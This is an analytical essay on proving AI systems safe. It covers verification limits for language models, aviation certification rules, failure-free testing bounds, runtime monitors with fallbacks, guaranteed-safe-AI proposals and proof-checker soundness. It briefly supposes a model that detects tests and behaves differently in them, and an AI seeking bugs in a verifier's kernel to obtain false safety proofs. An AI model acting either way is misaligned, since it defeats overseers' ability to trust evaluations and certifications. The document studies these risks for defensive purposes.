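As of late 2026, nobody seems to have proved a broad safety property of a whole large language model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main verification methods still work only on small networks. Most defences for language models, including training on human feedback to make them behave well, have no provable guarantees. The paper also predicts that proofs of individual properties will become possible for models with billions of parameters.

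Part of the trouble is that texts don't form a convenient region. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one, so a feasible proof needs a set of texts with structure it can exploit. Limits on how fast the output can change, like Murray's L, have been applied to models with billions of parameters, but they are defined using distances between lists of numbers. The same paper argues that they suit text badly, and that enforcing them prevents the sharp shifts of attention that a language model needs.

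*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves a result about parts of real language models. Researchers often study what a model is doing by training a more readable stand-in for one of its layers, with features they can label. In one example, the stand-in's strongest features for a request were about cultivating a pathogen. After a slight rewording, they were about workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

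Ladner and Althoff computed guaranteed limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the original layer when words in a sentence change to synonyms. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the difference in the later layers was probably too large for the features to mean much. Training a stand-in with the proof in mind cut the limit by about 90 per cent at one layer, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed active. GPT-2's own sensitivity to synonyms may explain this, since swapping one word for a synonym changed its next predicted token 21 per cent of the time. The verifiers also can't yet track a region of inputs through the whole model, so each layer is checked on a separate region. These guarantees cover a tool for reading the model and don't limit what the model will write.

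*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to proving something about behaviour. It gives a guaranteed lower limit on the probability that a model's answer to one fixed prompt is harmful, as judged by a classifier. A lower limit of 2 per cent would show that the model fails a standard allowing at most 1 per cent, but no lower limit can show that it passes. Certifying the model would require an upper limit for every prompt.

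Small classifiers that screen text for a larger model are easier to verify, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) is about formal guarantees for them. VNN-COMP includes two, each with a hidden layer of 128 neurons. One recognises when users ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases. Two tools settled all 1,080 claims, proving 418 and refuting 662. But the proofs don't cover the language model's step, so a user's new paraphrase may produce numbers outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

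Even a perfect robustness proof for a whole language model would not show that the model is harmless. It would cover only prompts close to the chosen ones, and closeness would have to be measured by meaning, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request. More importantly, robustness only requires the answer to stay the same, so a model that gave the same correct instructions for making a poison however the user phrased the request would be perfectly robust. Ruling that out requires a condition P that describes harm itself, and writing one is a central difficulty for proposals to build only AI that can be proved safe.

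## Aviation rules for machine learning

Aviation authorities have applied default-deny for decades. An airliner may not carry passengers until an authority has approved its design. Researchers have proved properties of the small ACAS Xu networks, but doing the same for a network that finds a runway in a camera image is much harder, because nobody can write down exactly which images show a runway. For machine learning, the authorities therefore set rules for which kinds of system may apply for approval, then judge the evidence for each one.

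### Which systems may apply

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the AI informs or advises a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person supervises and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, with a person watching from a distance or nobody involved.

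EASA published a concept paper with guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. It has since proposed formal rules, and in June it released a draft of the next concept paper (EASA, 2026).

| EASA document | Methods covered | Levels | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Learning from labelled examples, and to a lesser extent from unlabelled ones | 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance |
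| Proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Learning from labelled and unlabelled examples | 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds learning by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge | 1 to 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 |

The 2024 paper also limits what the AI may be responsible for. Each part of an aircraft system has an assurance level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled examples only at level D. It explains that it has little experience with such systems in operation, and that some methods for showing compliance at the highest levels don't exist yet.

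According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-training site, the proposed rules exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in operation, some hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools whose work no person checks independently. If that list is complete, the proposal covers slightly more than the 2024 guidance, which also excluded systems whose failure could be hazardous. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the June draft, reports that EASA considers only AI built for specific jobs to be certifiable at present, though the draft brings large language models into scope under strict limits.

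Systems that keep learning are a problem for any approval, because the evidence covers only the version that the authority examined. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA expects the two to need different methods. It plans to work within its existing rules, start with lower-risk uses and extend approval as it gains experience.

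Much of this is still provisional. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the proposed rules, and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA can handle individual projects under special conditions. Its AI programme manager said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

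Industry is also writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. The group published a statement of concerns about AI in 2021. In June 2026, workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the standard as planned for publication at the end of the year.

### What the applicant has to show

For conventional software, authorities rely on the DO-178C standard. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to the requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this tracing fails for a neural network because its behaviour comes from the training process and the parameters, which the requirements don't specify. The paper also cites a lack of determinism, but this seems less important.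 A network that has stopped learning gives the same output for the same input, apart from the rounding effects that Szász and colleagues exploited. The main problem is that nobody can identify which parameters meet a given requirement.

EASA's substitute is "learning assurance". The applicant must show that the training data are correct and represent the intended conditions, that the network performs well enough on data it has not seen, and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also asks what nobody should use the system for, whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong, and how the operator will notice if performance declines after approval. EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

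All this evidence applies to a stated operating domain, the conditions in which the system may work. One of EASA's examples is a camera system that guides a pilot to a landing. AIN's *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* (2024) describes it as being for hard-surface runways in daytime visual conditions, so the same network would not be approved for landings at night. A narrow domain makes the evidence easier to collect, but someone or something has to detect when the aircraft leaves it. A clock can detect nightfall, but a landing with an unusual reflection on a wet runway may meet every written condition and still differ from anything in the training data.

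EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and its aim has been described as bounded and managed uncertainty. An authority that approves systems on this basis cannot guarantee that it will reject every unsafe one, but it tries to make a wrong approval unlikely and to limit the damage if one happens.

### How many hours without a failure

A developer might hope to replace this evidence with a long enough run of successful tests. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is then

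(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p is 3/n, the right side is e⁻³, which is just under 0.05. So if the true failure rate were 3/n or more, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. After n trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 landings without a failure, for example, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one landing in 100 fails.

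The same bound holds for hours of operation. Aviation's usual target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so a test would need 3 billion hours without such a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years. One failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, even if nobody changed the system.

The next table applies the bound to the targets in EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes. It assumes a test fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

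| Failure | Assurance level | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

The arithmetic leads to the same limit EASA set in 2024, level C, though EASA did not give this as its reason.

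Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on the output. The reliability calculation for such a system is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would also take an impossible amount of testing.

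Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by calculating how confident an assessor should be after a period without failures. If the assessor initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of 1,000 more, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of a billion more. To be more confident, the assessor needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developers built the system.

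Aviation authorities already approve conventional software without calculating its failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) presents DO-178 as proof that regulators can verify numerical safety thresholds, which overstates what the standard does. The one-in-a-billion target applies to failures of aircraft systems. For the software inside those systems, DO-178C requires more thorough development and checking at higher assurance levels, but it does not derive a failure rate from that work.

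The same paper notes that no recorded commercial crash has been due to a failure in software developed under the standard. That record is impressive, but "failure" here means departing from the specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software did what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to wrong readings from a faulty sensor.

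The 3/n bound also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet for machine learning. The system has to stay fixed, so retraining the network restarts the count. The trials have to represent real use, and a year of flying in clear weather is little evidence of how the system performs in fog. The trials also have to be independent, but ten thousand simulated approaches to the same runway are not independent. The bound means little if a model can detect tests and behave differently in them.

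### A simple component that takes over

Runtime assurance lets an aircraft use a component that nobody can certify. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches control to a simple fallback if the unverified component is about to take the aircraft outside safe limits. Only the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the equipment they rely on have to meet the full standard.

Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the aircraft leaves R, whatever the unverified component does between two checks. "The aircraft is in R" is then an invariant, like the one for the message buffer, and proving it requires no knowledge of the neural network.

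Suppose a network drives an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second towards a line that it must not cross. The brakes can slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, and the monitor takes half a second to detect a problem and switch. In that half second, the network might speed up by as much as half a metre per second. The aircraft would then cover about 5.1 metres before braking and need another

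10.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 27.6 metres

to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over at least 33 metres from the line.

The method requires a known safe fallback and enough time to reach it. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but an aircraft in the air can't stop. One about to land can abort and climb away if it has enough fuel and engine power. If no manoeuvre would be safe, R is empty and a monitor can do nothing useful.

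Even with a good fallback, the monitor can act only on what it can measure. The 33-metre rule works because a simple instrument can measure the distance to the line. If the danger is a fuel truck that only a camera can detect, the monitor has to recognise trucks, and it may then be as hard to certify as the network. A monitor with very cautious limits will often interrupt safe driving, much as the eBPF verifier rejects safe programs.

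A fallback that sometimes fails can still help, because multiplying two modest failure rates gives a much lower one. If the network needs the fallback at most once in 10,000 hours, and the fallback fails at most once in 100,000 uses, the combined rate is one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, testing these figures separately would take only 30,000 hours and 300,000 uses of the fallback. But multiplying them assumes that the conditions that make the network fail don't also affect the fallback. Fog could make both fail, and Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies here too.

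Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a design of this kind for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). The networks are compact substitutes for large tables of advisories, so the design keeps parts of those tables for situations where a proof about the networks fails. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also treats such "safety nets" as a way to certify neural networks. According to mefby, EASA's June draft includes a related idea for Level 3, in which an independent oversight system replaces the person who would otherwise be watching.

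### Who draws the line

People set the limits in all these rules. The applicant proposes an operating domain, and the authority decides whether to accept it. The authority also decides which evidence counts as a means of compliance, sometimes in a document written for a single project.

The acceptable risk is also a choice. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes derives the one-in-a-billion target from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of those accidents due to aircraft systems. It then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a figure it calls arbitrary, and divides that tenth equally among them.

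The main objection to restricting the class is that it excludes systems that would save lives. EASA concedes that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods can't. Certifiers have traditionally assessed what happens when a system fails, and they give no credit for accidents it prevents. If an AI warning system would prevent ten crashes and cause one, rejecting it would lead to nine more crashes than certifying it, although nobody would blame the authority for them.

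EASA answers that the limits are temporary and that it will revisit them as experience grows. Bailey (2026), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the agency also wants to allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. According to mefby, the June draft goes further: a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower if an EASA board agrees. This would never apply where the system's failure could be catastrophic. Developers could also gather data in "shadow operations".

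The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, wants tighter limits instead. It considers black-box systems unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. That view would exclude most deep neural networks, even useful ones.

EASA's gradual approach seems reasonable up to level C, where a modest fleet can collect enough flight hours in a year. It is much less clear how operating experience could ever justify approval at level A. Even 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years without a catastrophic failure, and every significant update to the network would restart the count.

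## Proposals to build only AI that can be proved safe

Aviation authorities limit which machine-learning systems may apply for approval and then judge the evidence for each one. Two groups of researchers propose a stricter limit, under which developers would build only AI with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Neither proposal needs a procedure that can decide whether any given program is safe, because developers would design each system so that its safety can be proved.

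### Composing systems from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume that somebody has already written a "judge", a program J that takes an input i and an AI system's output o and returns true if the output is acceptable. They call a system M aligned if J(i, M(i)) is true for every input i.

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides, for every M, whether it has the property. But a developer can start with a few simple models that provably have the property and a few operations that provably preserve it. Any system the developer builds from those models by applying the operations finitely many times also has the property, by induction on the number of operations. This certified class is infinite, and a program could list its members one after another.

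The induction is valid, but the most natural operation, feeding one model's output into another, often fails to preserve the property. Suppose J accepts any output that differs from the input by at most 1, and M adds 1 to its input. M is aligned, but two copies of M in a row add 2, which J rejects. Chaining preserves alignment when J depends only on the output, because then only the last model in the chain matters. It also preserves halting, since a finite sequence of computations halts if each one does.

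An infinite class may still contain nothing useful. Pérez-Acle's programs that load a number and return it are also infinite in number and all safe. So the proposal depends on finding useful operations that have proofs, and Melo and colleagues work through only one simple example. In it, a network scores how likely an image is to show a cat. The score should be a probability, but the network might produce 1.3 or −0.2, so a final step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. This step is useful, and it is easy to prove that it keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the proof doesn't show that the image contains a cat. Melo and colleagues intend to apply the method to language models, but their paper doesn't offer a base operation that provably preserves anything like harmlessness.

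It does offer a filter that works with any model M that always halts. The system runs M, then uses a checker J to test the output. If J accepts the output, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a substitute that J accepts, such as a refusal. The combined system is aligned whatever M contains, so nobody has to understand M. This is default-deny applied to single outputs. It requires extra computing and loses some good answers that J wrongly rejects.

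With the filter, the whole difficulty lies in defining J. It is easy to write a J that checks whether a dose of medicine lies between two limits, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every harmful answer. Melo and colleagues agree that defining J is the main obstacle in practice. They compare the filter to Constitutional Classifiers, which are networks trained to block harmful outputs from a language model, but there is no proof that a trained network blocks every harmful output.

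### What halting secures

The filter needs M to halt because J can't evaluate an output that M never finishes. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, but a language model generates text until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers cap the length. An agent calls the model repeatedly until a task is done, and that loop might not end either. Melo and colleagues therefore want a limit on the whole system, such as a counter that eventually forces it into a final state it can't leave.

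The paper argues that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if the inputs also have a fixed size, as in the paper's neural-network example. With inputs of L bits, an assessor can run the system on all 2ᴸ of them and apply J each time. Without a size limit, the claim fails. Consider a system that takes a number n, runs a particular program for n steps, and produces a harmful output if the program has stopped by then and a harmless one otherwise. This system halts on every input, but it is aligned only if the program runs forever, and no general procedure can confirm that.

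Even with a size limit, checking every possible case is usually infeasible. An agent that receives L bits at each of T steps has 2ᴸᵀ possible input histories. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping such checks to something like 2⁸⁰ cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but ten characters of text, at 8 bits each, already have 2⁸⁰ possible values. An agent that reads a whole page would need a proof that covers many inputs at once, and knowing that the agent halts doesn't provide that proof.

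Melo and colleagues say plainly that halting doesn't make a system aligned. A program can do harm in its first second and then stop. Their other suggestion is to give the system a reason to stop, with the objective

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This only works if the system really pursues U. The paper itself starts from the worry that a trained system may pursue something other than the objective its developers gave it, so the counter seems much safer than the penalty.

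### A world model, a specification and a verifier

J looks at outputs, but harm happens in the world, and the same output can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework that covers consequences. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A "guaranteed safe" AI system has three things besides the AI itself:

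- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The world model can range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to a set of equations proved consistent with the laws of physics. One system can mix the two, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The guarantee can also vary in strength, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10.

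| Level | What the assessor does | What it learns if it finds no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | Nothing |
| 1–3 | Tests the system, from improvised trials to randomised test templates | The system passed those tests |
| 4–5 | Runs a tool that hunts for failures, at Level 5 with access to the system's internals | The tool found none |
| 6–7 | Runs a search that would cover every input if it went on forever | There has been no failure so far |
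| 8 | Runs such a search and calculates how much is left to cover | Any failure lies in the part still uncovered |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | The probability is within the limit, if the world model is right |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | The same, and people can check the proof themselves |

They consider Level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A Level 9 verifier is sound in the usual sense if the specification itself is about probability, such as "the chance of an accident in a year is at most one in 10,000".

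### A cooler with a bounded chance of disaster

Suppose a neural network controls the cooling of a chemical tank. Every minute it reads how many whole degrees the tank is above its target temperature, then sets the cooling power. At 10 degrees above target, the tank releases poisonous gas. The specification allows at most a one-in-10,000 chance of a release in any year.

The engineers' world model has two rules. When the tank is above target and the cooling is at full power, the temperature rises by one degree in the next minute with a probability of at most 1/11, and otherwise falls by one degree. When the tank is at its target, the temperature again rises by one degree with a probability of at most 1/11, and otherwise stays the same. The engineers don't know the exact probability, so the proof must hold for every value up to 1/11.

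The verifier first proves that the network chooses full power for every reading from 1 to 9. This is a claim about a region of inputs, like the claims about ACAS Xu, and existing tools can prove it for a small network. The remaining step is to derive a probability from this result.

One way is to give each temperature a score. At k degrees above target, the score is 10 to the power k − 10, which is 1 at the danger point, 0.1 one degree below it and 10⁻¹⁰ at the target. From any reading between 1 and 9, a rise multiplies the score by 10 and a fall divides it by 10. On average, the next score is therefore at most

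(1/11 × 10) + (10/11 × 1/10) = 1

times the current one. The average score can grow only while the tank is at its target, and then by less than 10⁻¹⁰ a minute. Since the score is never negative and equals 1 at the danger point, the chance of having reached that point is no larger than the average score. A tank that starts at its target and runs for the 525,600 minutes in a year has at most a chance of

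10⁻¹⁰ + 525,600 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

of releasing gas, or about one in 19,000. The system meets the specification, and nobody had to simulate a single year.

All of this is relative to the engineers' two rules. A pump might fail, or a hot summer might push the probability of a rise above 1/11. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

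(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in a million per minute. Over a year the formula gives about 0.59, so the assessor cannot rule out a 41 per cent chance of a release. For the world model to add no more risk than the proof allows, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰. Confirming that through observation alone would take about 57,000 years without a single discrepancy, by the 3/n bound, so the aviation authorities' problem with testing also applies to testing the world model.

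The formula is pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a disaster, although most would probably be harmless. Engineers also have other evidence for a model of a cooling tank, such as the physics of heat. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a form of runtime assurance, in which a backup takes over if the model's predictions are wrong. The guarantee can also cover only a short period, after which the system has to pass verification again or go into a safe mode. For one hour, an ε of one in a million per minute adds a risk of only about 0.006 per cent. But approving the system every hour for a year still adds up to the same 41 per cent, unless each new approval uses fresh evidence that the model still fits.

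They also point out that switching a system off can be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car. Any version of Melo and colleagues' counter that runs out at the wrong moment has this problem, so the system's final state has to be safe.

### Can anyone write the model and define harm?

A common objection is that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI system that can carry out elaborate and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, good enough models must also be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

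The first reply is right, but an honest guarantee can be too weak to use, as the 41 per cent figure shows. The second seems less convincing, because a dangerous system needs to predict only the results of the plan it has chosen, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the system might choose, including plans with side effects nobody has thought of. The system's predictions may also come from a trained network that no one can audit. The third is a good reason to write the assumptions down, since a regulator can then challenge them, but it doesn't show that they are true.

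People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a set of possible human actions and proving the system safe for all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. This works if the set includes everything people actually do, but fewer systems can be proved safe for a large set. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car may be provably safe only at very low speeds. If the engineers leave out sudden steps, they can certify a faster car, but the proof then depends on their assumption that pedestrians won't step out suddenly.

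The specification has similar difficulties. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could specify something easier to measure, but a capable system that optimises for the substitute may satisfy it while doing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. This answer is fair but limited, because most of those approaches don't promise a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that AI could help by drafting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions disagree.

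Their better answer is to specify less. Nobody can define formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can specify that the whole car must not hit anything. A specification can also be stricter than safety requires, so that it rejects some harmless behaviour and is easier to state. Dalrymple and colleagues' list of achievable early targets includes DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials. Other specialists are interested in narrow goals of this kind too. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Formal verification of security properties came ninth for importance, and the description was about blocking specific dangerous actions, such as unauthorised copying of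 data out of a system. (One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that could profit from such work, as the paper discloses.)

A narrow specification leaves the same gap that Heimdall found in eBPF programs. For example, a synthesiser that provably rejects every sequence on a list will still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

### The UK programme changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, has been trying to make this framework practical since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", which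 amounts to default-deny.

In November 2025 the programme gave up part of that plan when it stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Ammann's new plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million meant for specialised AI into tools for modelling, specification and proof. Another reason Ammann gives for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

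The programme now starts with cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure over the open internet. HACMS, an American military research programme from about a decade earlier, is a precedent. Its verified components, including the small operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

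This aim differs from certifying AI. A verified firewall could protect a water company from hackers who use AI, but its proof would cover the firewall, not any AI system. The May plan still includes, as a later step, controllers that contain neural networks, each with a monitor and a backup. It also supports research on certificates like the cooling tank's score. For a real power grid, nobody could find such a score by hand, so researchers train a network to propose one and a small trusted program checks it. A project at the University of Birmingham is working on a class of these certificates.

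The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has allocated all the money for tools, some of the theory projects have finished, and applications for cybersecurity funding are open. The May plan describes the tools and goals but doesn't report a finished verified system from the programme.

### What AI has done to the price of a proof

The effort required has always been the main obstacle to verified software. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that it had taken about 20 person-years, including work on new methods and tools, to prove the correctness of seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Few developers would put that much work into an ordinary program. Ammann notes that the effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system, and expects AI to change this.

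AI can now do much of the writing, as it did for Keel, the kernel's proof checker, where it produced tens of thousands of lines of proof. The number of lines doesn't show how much AI saved. Working that out would require comparing the price of the computing and the hours people spent on specifications and failed attempts with what the same job would have cost without AI. Ammann's plan gives no such figure, so the size of the saving is still unclear, although it could well be large.

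Even if AI makes proofs much cheaper, verification may not catch up, because AI also makes unverified software cheaper. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If the cost of proofs falls tenfold while the amount of new code grows a hundredfold, the share of software with proofs will shrink.

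AI does less to reduce the work of deciding what to prove. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The programme is funding tools to help them find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Dalrymple and colleagues expect to save work in another way, because a good specification and a general method of proof can be reused for many later systems, whereas thorough testing has to start again for each one.

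### A theorem about safe, trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that any system that is both safe and trusted must fail at some task that people can do. If this held for the ordinary meanings of the words, nobody could build guaranteed safe AI with fully human abilities. Their definitions are much stricter:

- A system is safe if it answers every problem correctly or abstains.
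- It is trusted if people accept the assumption that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

"Safe" here means that a system makes no false claims, whether or not it causes harm. A system that gave accurate instructions for making a poison would still count as safe.

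The simplest version of the proof adapts the argument for the halting problem. A system A judges whether programs always finish. It may answer "don't know", and it always gives the same answer to the same question. The program G queries A about G itself, runs forever if the answer is "yes", and otherwise stops at once. If A is safe, it therefore never answers "yes" about G, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A has a short proof that G finishes, but A can't answer "yes".

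A can't avoid this problem by assuming its own safety. It would then reach the same conclusion and answer "yes", which would make G run forever, so the answer would be false. Training a new system to give the right answer about G doesn't help either, because the new system would have its own version of G, as Pérez-Acle's enlarged certifiers do.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network. They also prove a version with a time limit T. For some programs, a person has a short proof that the program won't finish within T steps, but the system A must either run for nearly T steps or abstain. Another version weakens the safety requirement by letting a system state probabilities that are within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always finishes, it still always abstains on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99.

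Despite their theorem, Panigrahy and Sharan say that safety, trust and AGI may be compatible under looser definitions that are still useful in practice, and that a safe and trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they also suggest that programs that consult the AI about themselves may appear in practice once AI systems are general enough.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the proof relies on the prover being outside A. A second AI system that trusts A could prove that G stops as easily as a person could. If G instead consults Alice, a mathematician who never makes a false claim, she can't correctly announce that G stops, although her colleagues can prove that it does. By the same standard, there is a task on which Alice fails to match other people. The theorem means that a sound verifier will leave some safe programs undecided,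 which both proposals can tolerate.

### Four things a proof takes for granted

A guarantee can also fail even if its proof looks perfect, because it depends on Kang and Kim's four conditions: the verifier is sound, the theory is consistent, the definitions are adequate, and the model matches the deployed system.

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Adversarial testing by AI found the three soundness bugs fixed in Lean 4.34.0. An OpenAI model also helped find an earlier one, fixed in version 4.32.1, in Lean's kernel, the small core that does the final check of each proof. If a verifier accepts even one proof of a false statement, a developer could use that proof to "prove" that any system is safe, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

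These kernel bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs. A person who makes a mistake in a proof is unlikely to hit one by accident, but an AI system that gains from approval might search for one. Kang and Kim mention three defences: checking the proof again with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct in another system, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a simple proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

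The theory has to be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If it is consistent, then whenever it proves that something never happens, that claim is true. Suppose a theory proves that a program is safe, but the program in fact breaks the specification on some input. The theory can also prove that the program does so, by following it step by step, so the theory is inconsistent. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. But all proofs in one theory share this risk, and mathematicians have studied the usual theories for about a century.

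The definitions in a formal proof have to capture what people meant, and in a safety proof these include the specification. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof and Lean itself is sound, the statement in the file is a theorem. Somebody still has to read the definitions to check whether it is the theorem mathematicians wanted, and the catalogue of these Lean files listed its own review status as unchecked.

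A verifier, a theory and even a set of definitions can serve many proofs. But whether a model matches its system is a fact about the physical world, so somebody has to compare each deployed system with its own model, as the July breach showed. Attackers make this comparison harder because they look for anything the real system can do that the model can't. The rounding errors that undermined certificates for neural networks are another mismatch between model and system.

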